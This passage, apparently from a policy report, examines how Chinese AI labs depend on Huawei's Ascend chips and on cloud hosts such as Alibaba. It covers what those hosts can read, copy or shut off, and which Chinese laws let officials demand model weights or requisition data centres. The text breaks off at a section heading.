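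Chinese and foreign companies shipped about 2 million AI accelerators to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, according to industry figures cited by Chi and Xu, and the Chinese companies' share was rising. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate the market for AI servers. China's total AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops in September, up 146% in a year. If Moonshot's 20,000 Hopper chips are H800s or H200s, they would supply about 20 exaflops, which is less than 1% of that total if the official figure counts 16-bit arithmetic. China therefore has far more computing capacity than any one lab uses, but labs are short of large, well-connected clusters of good chips.

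*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it can't meet demand. At the same event, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months, but a new design doesn't help much if the factories are already full.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one of the tightest constraints on Ascend production. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly, and most of the world's supply comes from South Korea. Patel and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before US rules stopped the trade. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. The stockpile would last less than three years at the 2026 production target, even if Huawei used none of it in other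 chips.

More HBM was reaching China through a loophole. Finished chips below a certain processing power were still legal to export, so a Taiwanese company attached HBM stacks to cheap processors with weak solder, which buyers in China could melt to remove the memory.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei is nonetheless shipping what it calls its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. It may have a domestic supplier that it wants to protect from sanctions, or it may be repackaging foreign memory. If the memory is foreign, Washington could still restrict Ascend's supply, and a lab that moved to Ascend would be less free of American control than it seems.

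As of 2025, nearly all Ascend 910B and 910C chips used dies from TSMC in Taiwan, which Huawei had bought through another company in breach of US sanctions. Patel and colleagues estimate the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei has to replace that supply with dies from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. SMIC was expanding quickly, but a larger share of its chips were faulty than of TSMC's.

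The shortage has spread beyond Huawei. Chinese chipmakers raised prices by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive, the Russian technology site CNews reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Li (2026) identifies memory, advanced packaging and the links between chips as the industry's main problems in *China's AI chips hit three walls*.

Because Ascend chips are scarce, Huawei can choose which customers to supply first without formally refusing anyone, and this leverage would not appear in any contract. A lab entering a takeoff might want 50,000 more chips within weeks, and Huawei could put it at the front of the queue or leave it behind the state telecom operators. Huawei also needs chips for its own cloud and its Pangu models. Officials could help a favoured lab a good deal by influencing the order of deliveries, and outsiders would struggle to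 tell this from an ordinary delay.

### Who runs the Ascend clusters

Huawei is the most obvious host. According to TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*, the first CloudMatrix systems are in the company's own data centres in Wuhu, in eastern China. Customers of Huawei Cloud can rent the machines directly or send requests to a model that Huawei runs for them. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) covers the second option. But most models that Huawei serves this way have open weights, so their presence doesn't mean that the labs behind them are Huawei's tenants. For example, Huawei didn't need DeepSeek's permission or help to run R1.

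The state telecom operators are Huawei customers and could also host AI labs. China Telecom has shown that it can keep 8,192 Ascend chips working together on a long training run, which is more than most cloud companies have demonstrated in public. It has used them mainly for its own models. There is no public evidence that Moonshot, MiniMax or DeepSeek trains on a telecom operator's Ascend cluster.

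Zhipu may be the first to build a close tie of this kind. *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线*, an unverified user post on the Chinese finance site Eastmoney, describes a partnership that China Mobile and Zhipu signed on 6 November 2026. The partnership covers Chinese computing power, "token production" (inference), coding tools and products for industry. The post also claims that Zhipu has a separate team of more than 150 people working on training with Chinese chips, and repeats a rumour that Zhipu and DeepSeek each plan to train a 5-trillion-parameter model on them. If China Mobile does supply Zhipu with large amounts of computing power, a company owned by the central state will be hosting a frontier lab.

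City computing centres are more numerous but less powerful. Wuhan opened one with Ascend chips in 2021, and other cities followed. Typically the local government pays, Huawei supplies the machines, and nearby companies and universities rent them at subsidised prices. Wuhan's started with 100 petaflops, a third of a single CloudMatrix. Centres of that size could serve a finished model to local users, but they can't train a frontier model, and engineers can't easily link several over long distances. There is little sign that any leading lab depends on one, so a mayor who controlled one would have almost no hold over a lab's main work.

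The evidence of Ascend use is strongest for DeepSeek, which serves models on it, and Zhipu, which has trained on it. For Moonshot and MiniMax, the evidence is only that their models can run on it. It isn't clear that Huawei or a state operator owns the machines that any of these labs uses for its most important training.

### One supplier or several

Labs that move to Ascend would arguably exchange dependence on Nvidia for dependence on Huawei. Nvidia was subject to American law but had no interest in running a Chinese lab. Huawei competes with the labs, has worked closely with the Chinese state for years, and can't easily defy officials in Beijing. Its engineers took part in the best-documented large training runs on its chips. If a lab writes its kernels for CANN and designs its model around Ascend's strengths, it will need Huawei for repairs, software updates and its next batch of chips.

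A lab that owns its Ascend servers could probably keep them running for some time after a dispute with Huawei. Huawei has promised to publish CANN's source code, and DeepSeek has already published its serving software, so outside engineers can maintain more of the system than they could two years ago. Huawei's strongest leverage is its control over the supply of new chips. That matters greatly in a takeoff, when a lab would need to expand fast, but much less to a lab that already has enough chips.

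Most of the evidence that labs have other options concerns inference, the running of finished models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 ran on Ascend, Moore Threads and MetaX chips from its release day in June, according to Eastmoney's *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5 supports seven platforms, including Baidu's Kunlunxin, and Alibaba has its own chip, Zhenwu. FlagOS, a free software system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects 35 chips from 21 makers, and its developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. A lab with a finished model can therefore credibly threaten to move its inference elsewhere, as long as another provider has spare chips.

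Labs have fewer alternatives to Huawei for training at the largest scale. Meituan's 50,000-chip cluster suggests that others may exist, but Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker, which could equally be Huawei. Several of the alternatives also belong to conglomerates with their own clouds and models. A lab that switched from Huawei to Zhenwu chips to avoid relying on a competitor would then rely on Alibaba, which is also a competitor and may already be a shareholder in the lab.

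A wider choice of chips would protect a lab from Huawei, and perhaps from Alibaba, but would offer little protection from the state. All of these chipmakers are Chinese, and most need the same scarce memory and the same few advanced factories. Officials who wanted to limit a lab's growth could put pressure on SMIC, which is partly state-owned, without involving a cloud provider. This would be a slow and clumsy way to control a lab that already had its chips, since those chips would keep working.

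## What a host can see, copy or switch off

A host can stop the machines a lab is using today, which gives it more immediate control than a chipmaker, which can hold back the lab's next delivery. The host may also be able to read a model on those machines, depending mostly on what the lab has encrypted and who administers the servers.

### A model's path through a rented cluster

If Moonshot trained its next model on Alibaba Cloud's servers, it would first move its training data and code into Alibaba's storage. Cloud storage usually offers encryption at rest, which scrambles files before writing them to disk and uses a key to unscramble them when an authorised program reads them. This protects the files if someone steals the disk, but it protects them from the host only if the lab keeps the key. Many cloud customers let the host's software manage their keys because it is convenient, and the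 host could then decrypt their files.

Even a lab that keeps its own encryption keys must give the chips readable data, because computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a large model. When a program starts, it copies the weights from storage into the server's ordinary memory and then into the memory of the AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that without special hardware protection, anyone with deep enough control of the server can read the weights and users' prompts at this stage. That includes whoever runs the hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine among customers) and potentially anyone with physical access to the server.

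A training run regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a breakdown. Each checkpoint contains the current weights and the running averages that the training method uses to calculate its next adjustments. A common format needs about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 39 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes for the finished weights. A host with the full checkpoint, the code and the data could continue the training as well as run the model.

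Checkpoints may sit in storage for months, which makes them easier to copy than numbers passing through a chip. A host that could read the files would not need access for long. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, it could copy the full checkpoint in about nine hours and the finished weights in less than 40 minutes.

Once the model is in use, its prompts and answers also pass through the host's machines. In a takeoff, many would be part of the lab's own research, such as code written by the model and the results of its experiments. A stolen copy of the weights soon goes out of date, but a host that could keep reading this traffic would learn how the lab was improving its models.

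Even if a lab encrypts everything it can, the host still knows how many chips the lab rents, how much power they draw and how much data goes in and out. If a lab's computing use rose tenfold without any new customers, the host might guess that something important had happened. Alibaba Cloud's *Service Agreement*, its standard contract for customers in mainland China, lets the company monitor and log "service usage behavior", but not the customer's business data.

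The host can stop the work at any of these stages by locking the storage, disconnecting the network or turning off the power, and encryption does not prevent this.

### Shared, dedicated and colocated servers

Labs can rent computing in several ways, which give the host different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | What the host runs | What it could read | How it could stop the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
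| Shared cloud instances | Hardware, hypervisor, storage | Files whose keys it holds, and unprotected memory | Suspend the account |
| Dedicated cluster | Hardware, network and usually the management software | Much the same, unless the lab alone administers the servers | Suspend the account, or cut the network or power |
| The lab's own servers in someone else's building (colocation) | Building, power, cooling, outside connections | Power use and traffic volume; contents only by tampering with the machines | Cut the power or network, or keep the lab's staff out |

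On a shared instance, the customer rents part of a physical machine. The Service Agreement makes Alibaba responsible for the layers below the operating system, from which an operator could read an unprotected instance's memory. On a managed platform, Alibaba is also responsible for the security of the virtual machines, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance Practice Overview*.

A dedicated cluster has no other tenants who could spy on the lab, but the risk from the host remains. Moonshot's reported 20,000 chips are probably in such a cluster, since a large training run needs machines that work closely together.

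Colocation gives the lab the most privacy. To see or copy the lab's data, the operator would have to open the servers or attach equipment to them, which the lab's staff might notice, and encryption would keep the disks unreadable once the machines were off. But the lab still relies on the operator for electricity. In a dispute, the lab could move its servers if the operator let them leave the building, though moving thousands would take weeks at least.

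Alibaba Cloud's *Security Compliance FAQs* state that it accesses customer data only with permission and that it logs and audits all such access. This is a promise about how staff behave, and Alibaba itself keeps the logs. The promise still has some value, because secretly copying a tenant's model would probably require several employees to cooperate, and other companies would hesitate to store anything valuable with Alibaba if they found out.

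### Hardware that hides data from the host

Confidential computing uses features of the chips to protect data while a program is running. The processor sets aside a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never has. A lab could use it to run a secret model roughly as follows:

1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere.
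2. The rented machine starts in its protected mode, and its chips produce a signed report of the software they have loaded. This step is called attestation.
3. The lab compares the report with reference values from the chips' makers.
4. If they match, the lab sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the sealed area.

Nvidia introduced this protection for AI chips with Hopper. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts data travelling between it and the ordinary processor, but not data in its own memory or on its NVLink connections to other AI chips. Blackwell encrypts these too. Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba uses Hopper chips, so it would have the weaker version at best. An administrator couldn't read a protected Hopper's memory with just a software command, but someone with specialist equipment and physical custody of the machine would have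 more unencrypted data to target than on a Blackwell.

On a single server, the protection slows serving a model slightly and training one more. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on eight Blackwell B200 chips with the protection on and off. Serving MiniMax's M2.7 model was about 1.5% slower on four chips and 3% slower on eight, though poorly configured software could lose 30 to 40%. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13% slower because the chips had to encrypt the results they exchanged. If the same loss applied to a cluster of 20,000 chips, a lab would lose the work of 2,000 to 2,600 of them, which would be a large loss in a close race.

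They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least two servers at one byte per parameter, and training would need hundreds or thousands. They also measured only speed and assumed the security worked. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined the security itself in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and reported the problems they found to Nvidia.

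Alibaba already sells this kind of protection in China. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* (2026) is a guide to machines in Beijing with one or eight Nvidia chips. According to the guide, Alibaba's own system software can still reset a protected chip but can't read the sensitive data on it. Alibaba Cloud markets these machines for training and inference, and sells them in selected regions through its sales staff. Its *Confidential computing solutions* presents the company's confidential AI product mainly as a way to protect inference. None of the independent labs is publicly known to train its main models on such machines.

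A lab that used them would still have to trust Alibaba to some extent. The guide requires Alibaba's version of Linux inside the protected machine and has customers download the checking software from Alibaba's servers. That software then uses an Alibaba service to check whether the chip's certificate is still valid. This is convenient for a bank that wants to satisfy its auditors, but a lab that regarded Alibaba as the threat would need to inspect all of this carefully or find independent versions.

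Ascend is further behind. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a project by Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, built a research prototype on the older Ascend 910A using modified firmware. The design does not try to prevent denial of service, such as a host turning the chip off. Huawei has since added some protection to products based on Kunpeng, its line of ordinary server processors. Kunpeng's *Feature Updates* announce support for "Ascend single-card inference tasks" in protected containers. But each Ascend chip in a CloudMatrix system has about 128 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fill the memory of 22 chips. Protecting one card at a time is therefore no use for serving a frontier model, let alone training one.

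That may change soon. Kunpeng's *Introduction* to the kit for its newer 950 processor lists AI model protection among the uses. But confidential computing always requires trust in the company that makes the chip and signs its firmware. A lab using an Nvidia machine at Alibaba would rely on Nvidia, an American company, to keep its secrets from Alibaba, a Chinese one. On an Ascend machine at China Telecom, the lab could in principle keep its secrets from China Telecom but would have to trust Huawei. If it rented the Ascend machine from Huawei Cloud, Huawei would be both host and chipmaker, and the protection would be worth much less.

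### What the service terms allow

The clouds' standard public contracts give them broad rights to suspend customers. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars will probably have negotiated its own terms, as MiniMax may have done in the unpublished parts of its agreement with Alibaba. The standard terms are still evidence of what a cloud provider asks for when it writes the contract alone.

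In its Service Agreement, Alibaba promises not to use or disclose a customer's business data except to provide the service, under a separate agreement with the customer, or when the authorities legally require it. Those legal requirements can come from "policy documents" as well as laws and regulations, and their scope depends on Chinese law.

Alibaba may suspend or end service if a customer breaks any of a long list of rules, including one against harming the "legitimate rights and interests" of Alibaba or its affiliates. If the breach is serious, Alibaba may also delete all the customer's data. Alibaba Cloud's *General Terms of Service* add that the company doesn't guarantee any service permanently and may change what it offers because of its business strategy or major changes in national policy.

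Huawei Cloud's international customer agreement lets Huawei freeze an account because of "an order or request from a national authority" and suspend a customer whose activities could expose Huawei to regulatory risk. In either case, Huawei can end the contract immediately and delete the customer's content. The agreement also bars customers from using the service to "build a competitive product or services". Because Huawei sells its own Pangu models, that ban, read literally, could cover almost any AI lab, though it is probably aimed at rival clouds. The agreement for mainland customers may differ.

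Tencent appears more protective of its customers, at least abroad. Tencent Cloud's *Government Request Policy Rest of the World* (2026) says the company does not automatically comply with requests, may warn the affected user first and may challenge demands for secrecy. Tencent expects officials to write in English and cite the law they rely on. Police demands for user data fall under separate guidelines, however, and the policy excludes mainland China, so a lab in Beijing that rents Tencent's machines in Shanghai can't rely on it.

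Suing the host would not help much. For subscriptions, Alibaba's liability is limited to what the customer paid for the affected service for the time it was down. If a customer rented 20,000 chips at an illustrative $2 an hour, Alibaba would owe at most $9.6 million for a ten-day shutdown. Its agreement also excuses both parties if "government actions" prevent them from performing it, and the customer would have to sue in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city.

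Both companies leave backups to the customer. If a lab's latest copy outside the host were a week old, a sudden cut-off would destroy or lock up about $6.7 million of computing on a cluster of that size. Daily copies would reduce the loss to less than $1 million. The lab would still need other chips to resume work, and each backup adds a place from which someone might take the model.

### What open weights leave for a host to take

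Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax publish many of their models, so a host would gain nothing by secretly copying one of those. Anyone can follow the public guides that accompany vllm-kunlun's *Release Notes* to run Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 on Baidu's Kunlun chips.

A lab that publishes its models still needs chips, so its host has just as much power to cut it off. If Alibaba suspended Moonshot, other clouds could keep serving the published Kimi models, but Moonshot would lose the income from its own service and perhaps the ability to train the next Kimi.

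Unreleased models are worth much more to a host than released ones. If a lab publishes each model two months after finishing it, a host that copies it on the first day gets a two-month head start, which is useful but hardly decisive in ordinary competition. If the lab withholds a model that can speed up AI research, the copy stays valuable until the lab releases the model. Labs may also have larger experimental models that they never intend to publish because running them costs too much.

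The published weights also don't include the training data, the practice tasks and grading programs used in later training, or the records of failed experiments. A competitor with these could avoid months of mistakes. Much of this material may be stored with the same host as the checkpoints, and a lab that guards its weights closely may be less careful with old log files.

### Running a copy without the lab

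A stolen model is more useful to a host that has its own AI researchers. Alibaba has its Qwen team, and Huawei has engineers who have trained very large models, so either could use an unreleased Kimi model and probably improve it. A city computing centre with a few hundred chips and no research staff could do little except pass the files to someone else.

Even Alibaba would not gain control of Moonshot this way, because Moonshot's researchers would still decide what to build next. A host with low-level control might also spoil a model by interfering with its training run, for example by corrupting data. Changing the model's behaviour in a chosen way without the lab noticing would take much more skill, and confidential computing makes tampering with memory easier to detect.

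A lab would be in the most danger if its host copied its best model and then suspended its account. The host would have both the model and the chips the lab had been renting, and could use them to run thousands of copies on AI research. It wouldn't need the lab's cooperation, particularly if the model could do most of the researchers' work. If Alibaba did this to Moonshot, Moonshot could restart from a backup on another cloud, but probably with far fewer chips. If Moonshot had kept the weights inside a working confidential system and held the only key, Alibaba would get back 20,000 chips but couldn't read the model's files.

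## What Chinese law lets the state demand of a host or a lab

A host might copy a lab's model or stop its work for commercial reasons, or because an official told it to. Several Chinese laws let officials demand help from companies, and nearly all apply to the lab as well as the host. These laws give officials good grounds for obtaining a copy of a model and several ways to stop a company from operating. Outside a national emergency, they give officials much weaker grounds for telling researchers what to build.

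| Law or rule | Who must comply | What officials can demand | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Any organisation or citizen | Support, files, entry to restricted sites, temporary use of buildings | Officers must act lawfully and carry the right papers |
| Data Security Law, 2021 | Whoever holds the data | Data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | "Strict" approval within the state |
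| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Network operators | Technical support for police and state security | The agencies' own work must be lawful |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law, 2010 | Any organisation or individual | Equipment, premises and services | A decision by the legislature's standing committee and an order from the president |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China | Details of training data and algorithms, technical help | Inspection by a regulator |
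| Technology export rules, tightened in October 2026 | Companies sending listed technology abroad | Registration, and a licence for restricted technology | Application to the commerce ministry |

### What the security agencies can ask for

Foreign governments worry most about the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies, including those of the police and the military, to call on companies and individuals for this help. Translators differ on how forceful Article 14 is. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says the agencies may "request" help, while Du and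 Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, write that they may "require" it. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

Article 16 would be more useful to an agency that wanted a model. Officers with the right papers may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take away "files, materials or items", which seems to cover a disk of model weights. Under Article 17 they may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, but they must return them promptly after the task and pay for their use. Article 17 arguably covers a data centre, but it would be a strained basis for keeping 20,000 chips for a year.

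Anyone who obstructs intelligence officers risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for a company that simply declines to help.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law applies more directly to a model. When the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime, the organisations that hold it must cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would presumably include weights and training logs. The agencies must go through "strict approval procedures", but they don't need a court's approval. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $74,000. That is too little to matter to Alibaba, so if it complies, it does so for other reasons.

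Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies "technical support and assistance". The law defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That definition covers both Alibaba Cloud and Moonshot. None of the law's penalty articles mentions the duty to assist.

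Under the same law, cyberspace regulators may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose, and must keep trade secrets confidential. An inspector who passed Moonshot's weights to a state laboratory to help it build a better model would be breaking the law. But the law leaves the state to discipline its own officials, and the restriction doesn't clearly apply to intelligence officers acting under other statutes.

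The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks "within the People's Republic of China", which in Chinese legal usage means the mainland and, as CSET's translators note, excludes Hong Kong and Macao. A lab that rented machines in Hong Kong would be outside this law, but the National Intelligence Law would still cover its staff in Beijing, because that law applies to citizens and organisations wherever they keep their servers.

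### Taking the machines in an emergency

The National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the state demand the most. If a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security requires it, the legislature's standing committee can decide on a full or partial mobilisation, which the president then orders. The state may then requisition civilian equipment and premises if its own reserves fall short, and may put information networks under special control. It can also assign military research and production to companies, and call on working-age citizens for defence duties. It must return requisitioned property where possible and compensate the owners.

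These mobilisation powers would cover the data centre and, at least on paper, the researchers, and are the nearest thing in the statutes to a power of direction. But mobilisation is public and designed for war or the threat of one. If the government announced a mobilisation because Moonshot had built an extraordinary model, it would reveal the model to foreign intelligence services. The government would more likely use the law to take over computing in a crisis over Taiwan than to take control of a lab's lead in peacetime.

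### AI services, and the law that does not yet exist

China regulates generative AI mainly through interim measures that the internet regulator and six other bodies issued in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. In practice, a lab can't offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public until officials have cleared it. If regulators inspect the company, it must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and give them technical and data support.

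However, the measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. They cover Zhipu's public chatbot but wouldn't cover a secret system that Zhipu used only for its own research. The measures would give regulators little power over a model that a lab kept to itself during a takeoff. Regulators could still threaten the lab's public products, which would hurt a lab that needed the revenue but not one with plenty of investors' money.

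A broader law may close this gap. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised on 31 July to speed up work on an AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official in the agency's high-technology department, said on 3 November that the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms. He said it would also set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

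China had no national AI law at the time of the announcement, and Wang gave no date for one. If the standards apply from the start of training, officials could inspect a model before its release, which the 2023 measures don't clearly allow. Rules on computing power could also require hosts to report very large training runs, for example, a kind of duty that American and European policymakers have discussed too. But the planned law has no public draft, so it is unclear whether it will include such duties.

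### Controls on taking a model out of the country

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports in a joint notice, *就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of these technologies, and must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The duty also applies when a foreign party takes over the technology's owner, such as a lab.

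Under the draft, a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in the Data Security Law, could not leave China. A model trained on "important data", the next category down, would need a licence to leave, however small the model. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, lists other thresholds, including more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Chan (2026) notes in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

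The computing threshold is high by the standards of past Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters used per token × tokens. For Zhipu's GLM-5, this is 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% of the threshold. But if Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba contains 20,000 chips as fast as the H100, and training used 40% of their peak speed, a training run there would reach the threshold in about five months. A lab far ahead of the rest of the world would also probably be in the top ten for capability, however little compute it had used.

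Labs can still serve foreign customers from machines in China. The commerce ministry's spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), said that access through an app or API does not count as exporting a model. Installing a restricted model abroad does count, but a company that installs it on its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Companies that open-source their technology also get automatic licences, and the rules exempt anything already public. Yuyuan Tantian reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered under the temporary system and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing deals.

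The exception for a company's own cloud appears to help Alibaba more than its tenants. Alibaba could install Qwen in its own Singapore data centres with an automatic licence. If Moonshot rented machines from a Malaysian company, it would probably need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could delay or refuse. The draft would therefore make labs even more dependent on Chinese hosts, as Washington's November rule already did.

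Founders also face personal penalties. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes border rules that took effect on 15 September. If Chinese citizens break the technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry and other authorities can stop them leaving the country. A founder who sent weights abroad might also risk a spying charge. The definition of espionage in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers illegally supplying data related to national security, as well as formal state secrets. According to NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence centre, the law doesn't define national security interests.

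Chinese law also limits how far a host can obey the US. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* describes Beijing's response to US guidance against using Ascend chips. The commerce ministry called the US measures potentially discriminatory and invoked a law under which China can punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions. A Chinese cloud provider that refused to run a lab's models on Ascend because of American pressure could therefore face punishment in China.

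### Party committees, special shares and summonses

Much of the state's influence over companies comes from outside these statutes. China's Company Law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more Party members work. Their powers depend on who owns the company. In a state company such as China Telecom, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the Party controls the careers of senior managers. In a private company, the committee is supposed to promote Party policy and encourage the company to obey the law, but it has no general right to overrule the board.

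Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have Party committees. Little is public about what such committees do at Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu. A committee could tell officials what is happening inside a company and give them someone to call, but its existence doesn't show that it makes decisions about models or customers. Many members are ordinary employees, and the committee's public activities are often study sessions and volunteering.

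Golden shares are a more direct tool. A state fund typically buys about 1% of a subsidiary and receives a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. State investors took such a stake in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021. A fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in early 2023, and press reports at the time described talks about a similar arrangement at Tencent.

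The known golden shares are mostly in news, video and social media companies, where the state wants to control content. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and the independent labs have no well-documented golden shares. If the state took one in a lab, the director it appointed could learn about an unusual model early and perhaps block its release. But a veto would not let the director set the lab's research programme.

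Regulators also summon executives for what Chinese officials call an interview. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law lets provincial or higher authorities do this if they find a significant security risk in a network, and the company must then correct the problem. Regulators also hold interviews over many other matters, including prices, lending and content. They have summoned the heads of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, and executives from Tencent and Baidu. An interview carries no penalty itself, but executives know that ignoring it may lead to an investigation.

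Cloud companies need telecom licences to sell computing in mainland China, and labs need clearance for their public services. Under the Cybersecurity Law, regulators can revoke a company's operating licence for serious breaches, such as failing to check customers' identities or remove banned content. Any company with millions of users will have broken some rule of this kind, so officials who want to pressure it can usually find a lawful reason.

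Large companies sometimes change a product at the first sign of a rule, before anyone has to punish them. In July 2026, China Law & Practice reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had disabled custom AI agents ahead of new rules on AI that imitates people. The agents were a consumer product that both companies could do without, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave if a ministry wanted their most valuable model.

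### Does the wording of the intelligence law matter?

China scholars have argued about the National Intelligence Law since it took effect, mostly because of Huawei. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, warned that the law created "ill-defined and open-ended" duties. The drafters had softened some duties and made it less clear who had to perform them, but Tanner still considered the final version broad. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, describes Article 7 as an order to all Chinese people and companies to steal secrets abroad.

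This side has a good argument from the text. Article 7 applies to every organisation and has no exception for private companies, commercial secrets or requests that would damage a business. If an intelligence officer asks Alibaba Cloud for a customer's files, Alibaba's lawyers cannot point to a clause that clearly entitles the company to refuse.

Huawei argued for a narrower reading. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and, the Financial Times reported, submitted it to the US telecoms regulator. Zhong Lun's lawyers concluded that the Chinese authorities could not compel Huawei to put back doors in its equipment. Clifford Chance, a London firm, reviewed their work and broadly agreed, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found that the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

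The law's text supports a narrow reading better than a company's paid opinion does. Articles 7 and 14 require intelligence work to follow the law, and Article 8 requires the agencies to protect the rights of individuals and organisations. Article 11 describes their task as gathering information about foreign threats to national security and about Chinese people or groups who work with those behind them. On this reading, Article 7 states a general duty, and other provisions determine what an officer may demand. An agency investigating a foreign spy at Moonshot could ask Alibaba for records. It would have a weaker legal claim to Moonshot's model if it wanted the model only because it was good.

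This limit may be unenforceable. A company can complain to the authorities if an agency exceeds its powers, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Party and are very unlikely to block a demand from state security. An agency could also describe almost any powerful model as a matter of national security, and the draft export list already treats the most capable models as one.

Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, founder of the translation site China Law Translate, and Donald Clarke, a professor at George Washington University, think the argument over wording misses the point. Daum reads the law more narrowly than its foreign critics do, but doesn't conclude that Chinese companies can refuse the state. Clarke examined Zhong Lun's opinion in detail and found it unconvincing. In remarks quoted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, he said that the government can pressure a company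 in many ways besides prosecution, and that China "does not recognize any limits to government power". The law also doesn't settle what provincial and local officials might demand.

A statute makes it easier for the state to get compliance, but has less effect on its ability to give orders. An official who can cite an article of law needs fewer favours, and a manager who hands over a customer's data can tell the board that the law required it. A written duty may also affect how a cautious employee responds to an unexpected visit at night.

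For hosts and labs inside China, Clarke's argument is the stronger one. Huawei could say that foreign law governed its equipment abroad, and Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said in 2019 that Beijing asks companies to obey local law overseas. Moonshot can't make that argument about servers in China. The state can still face practical limits even where the law sets none. Officials may disagree about who should get a model, and they can't use legal power to extract unwritten knowledge from researchers who don't want to share it.

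### What an order to the host would add

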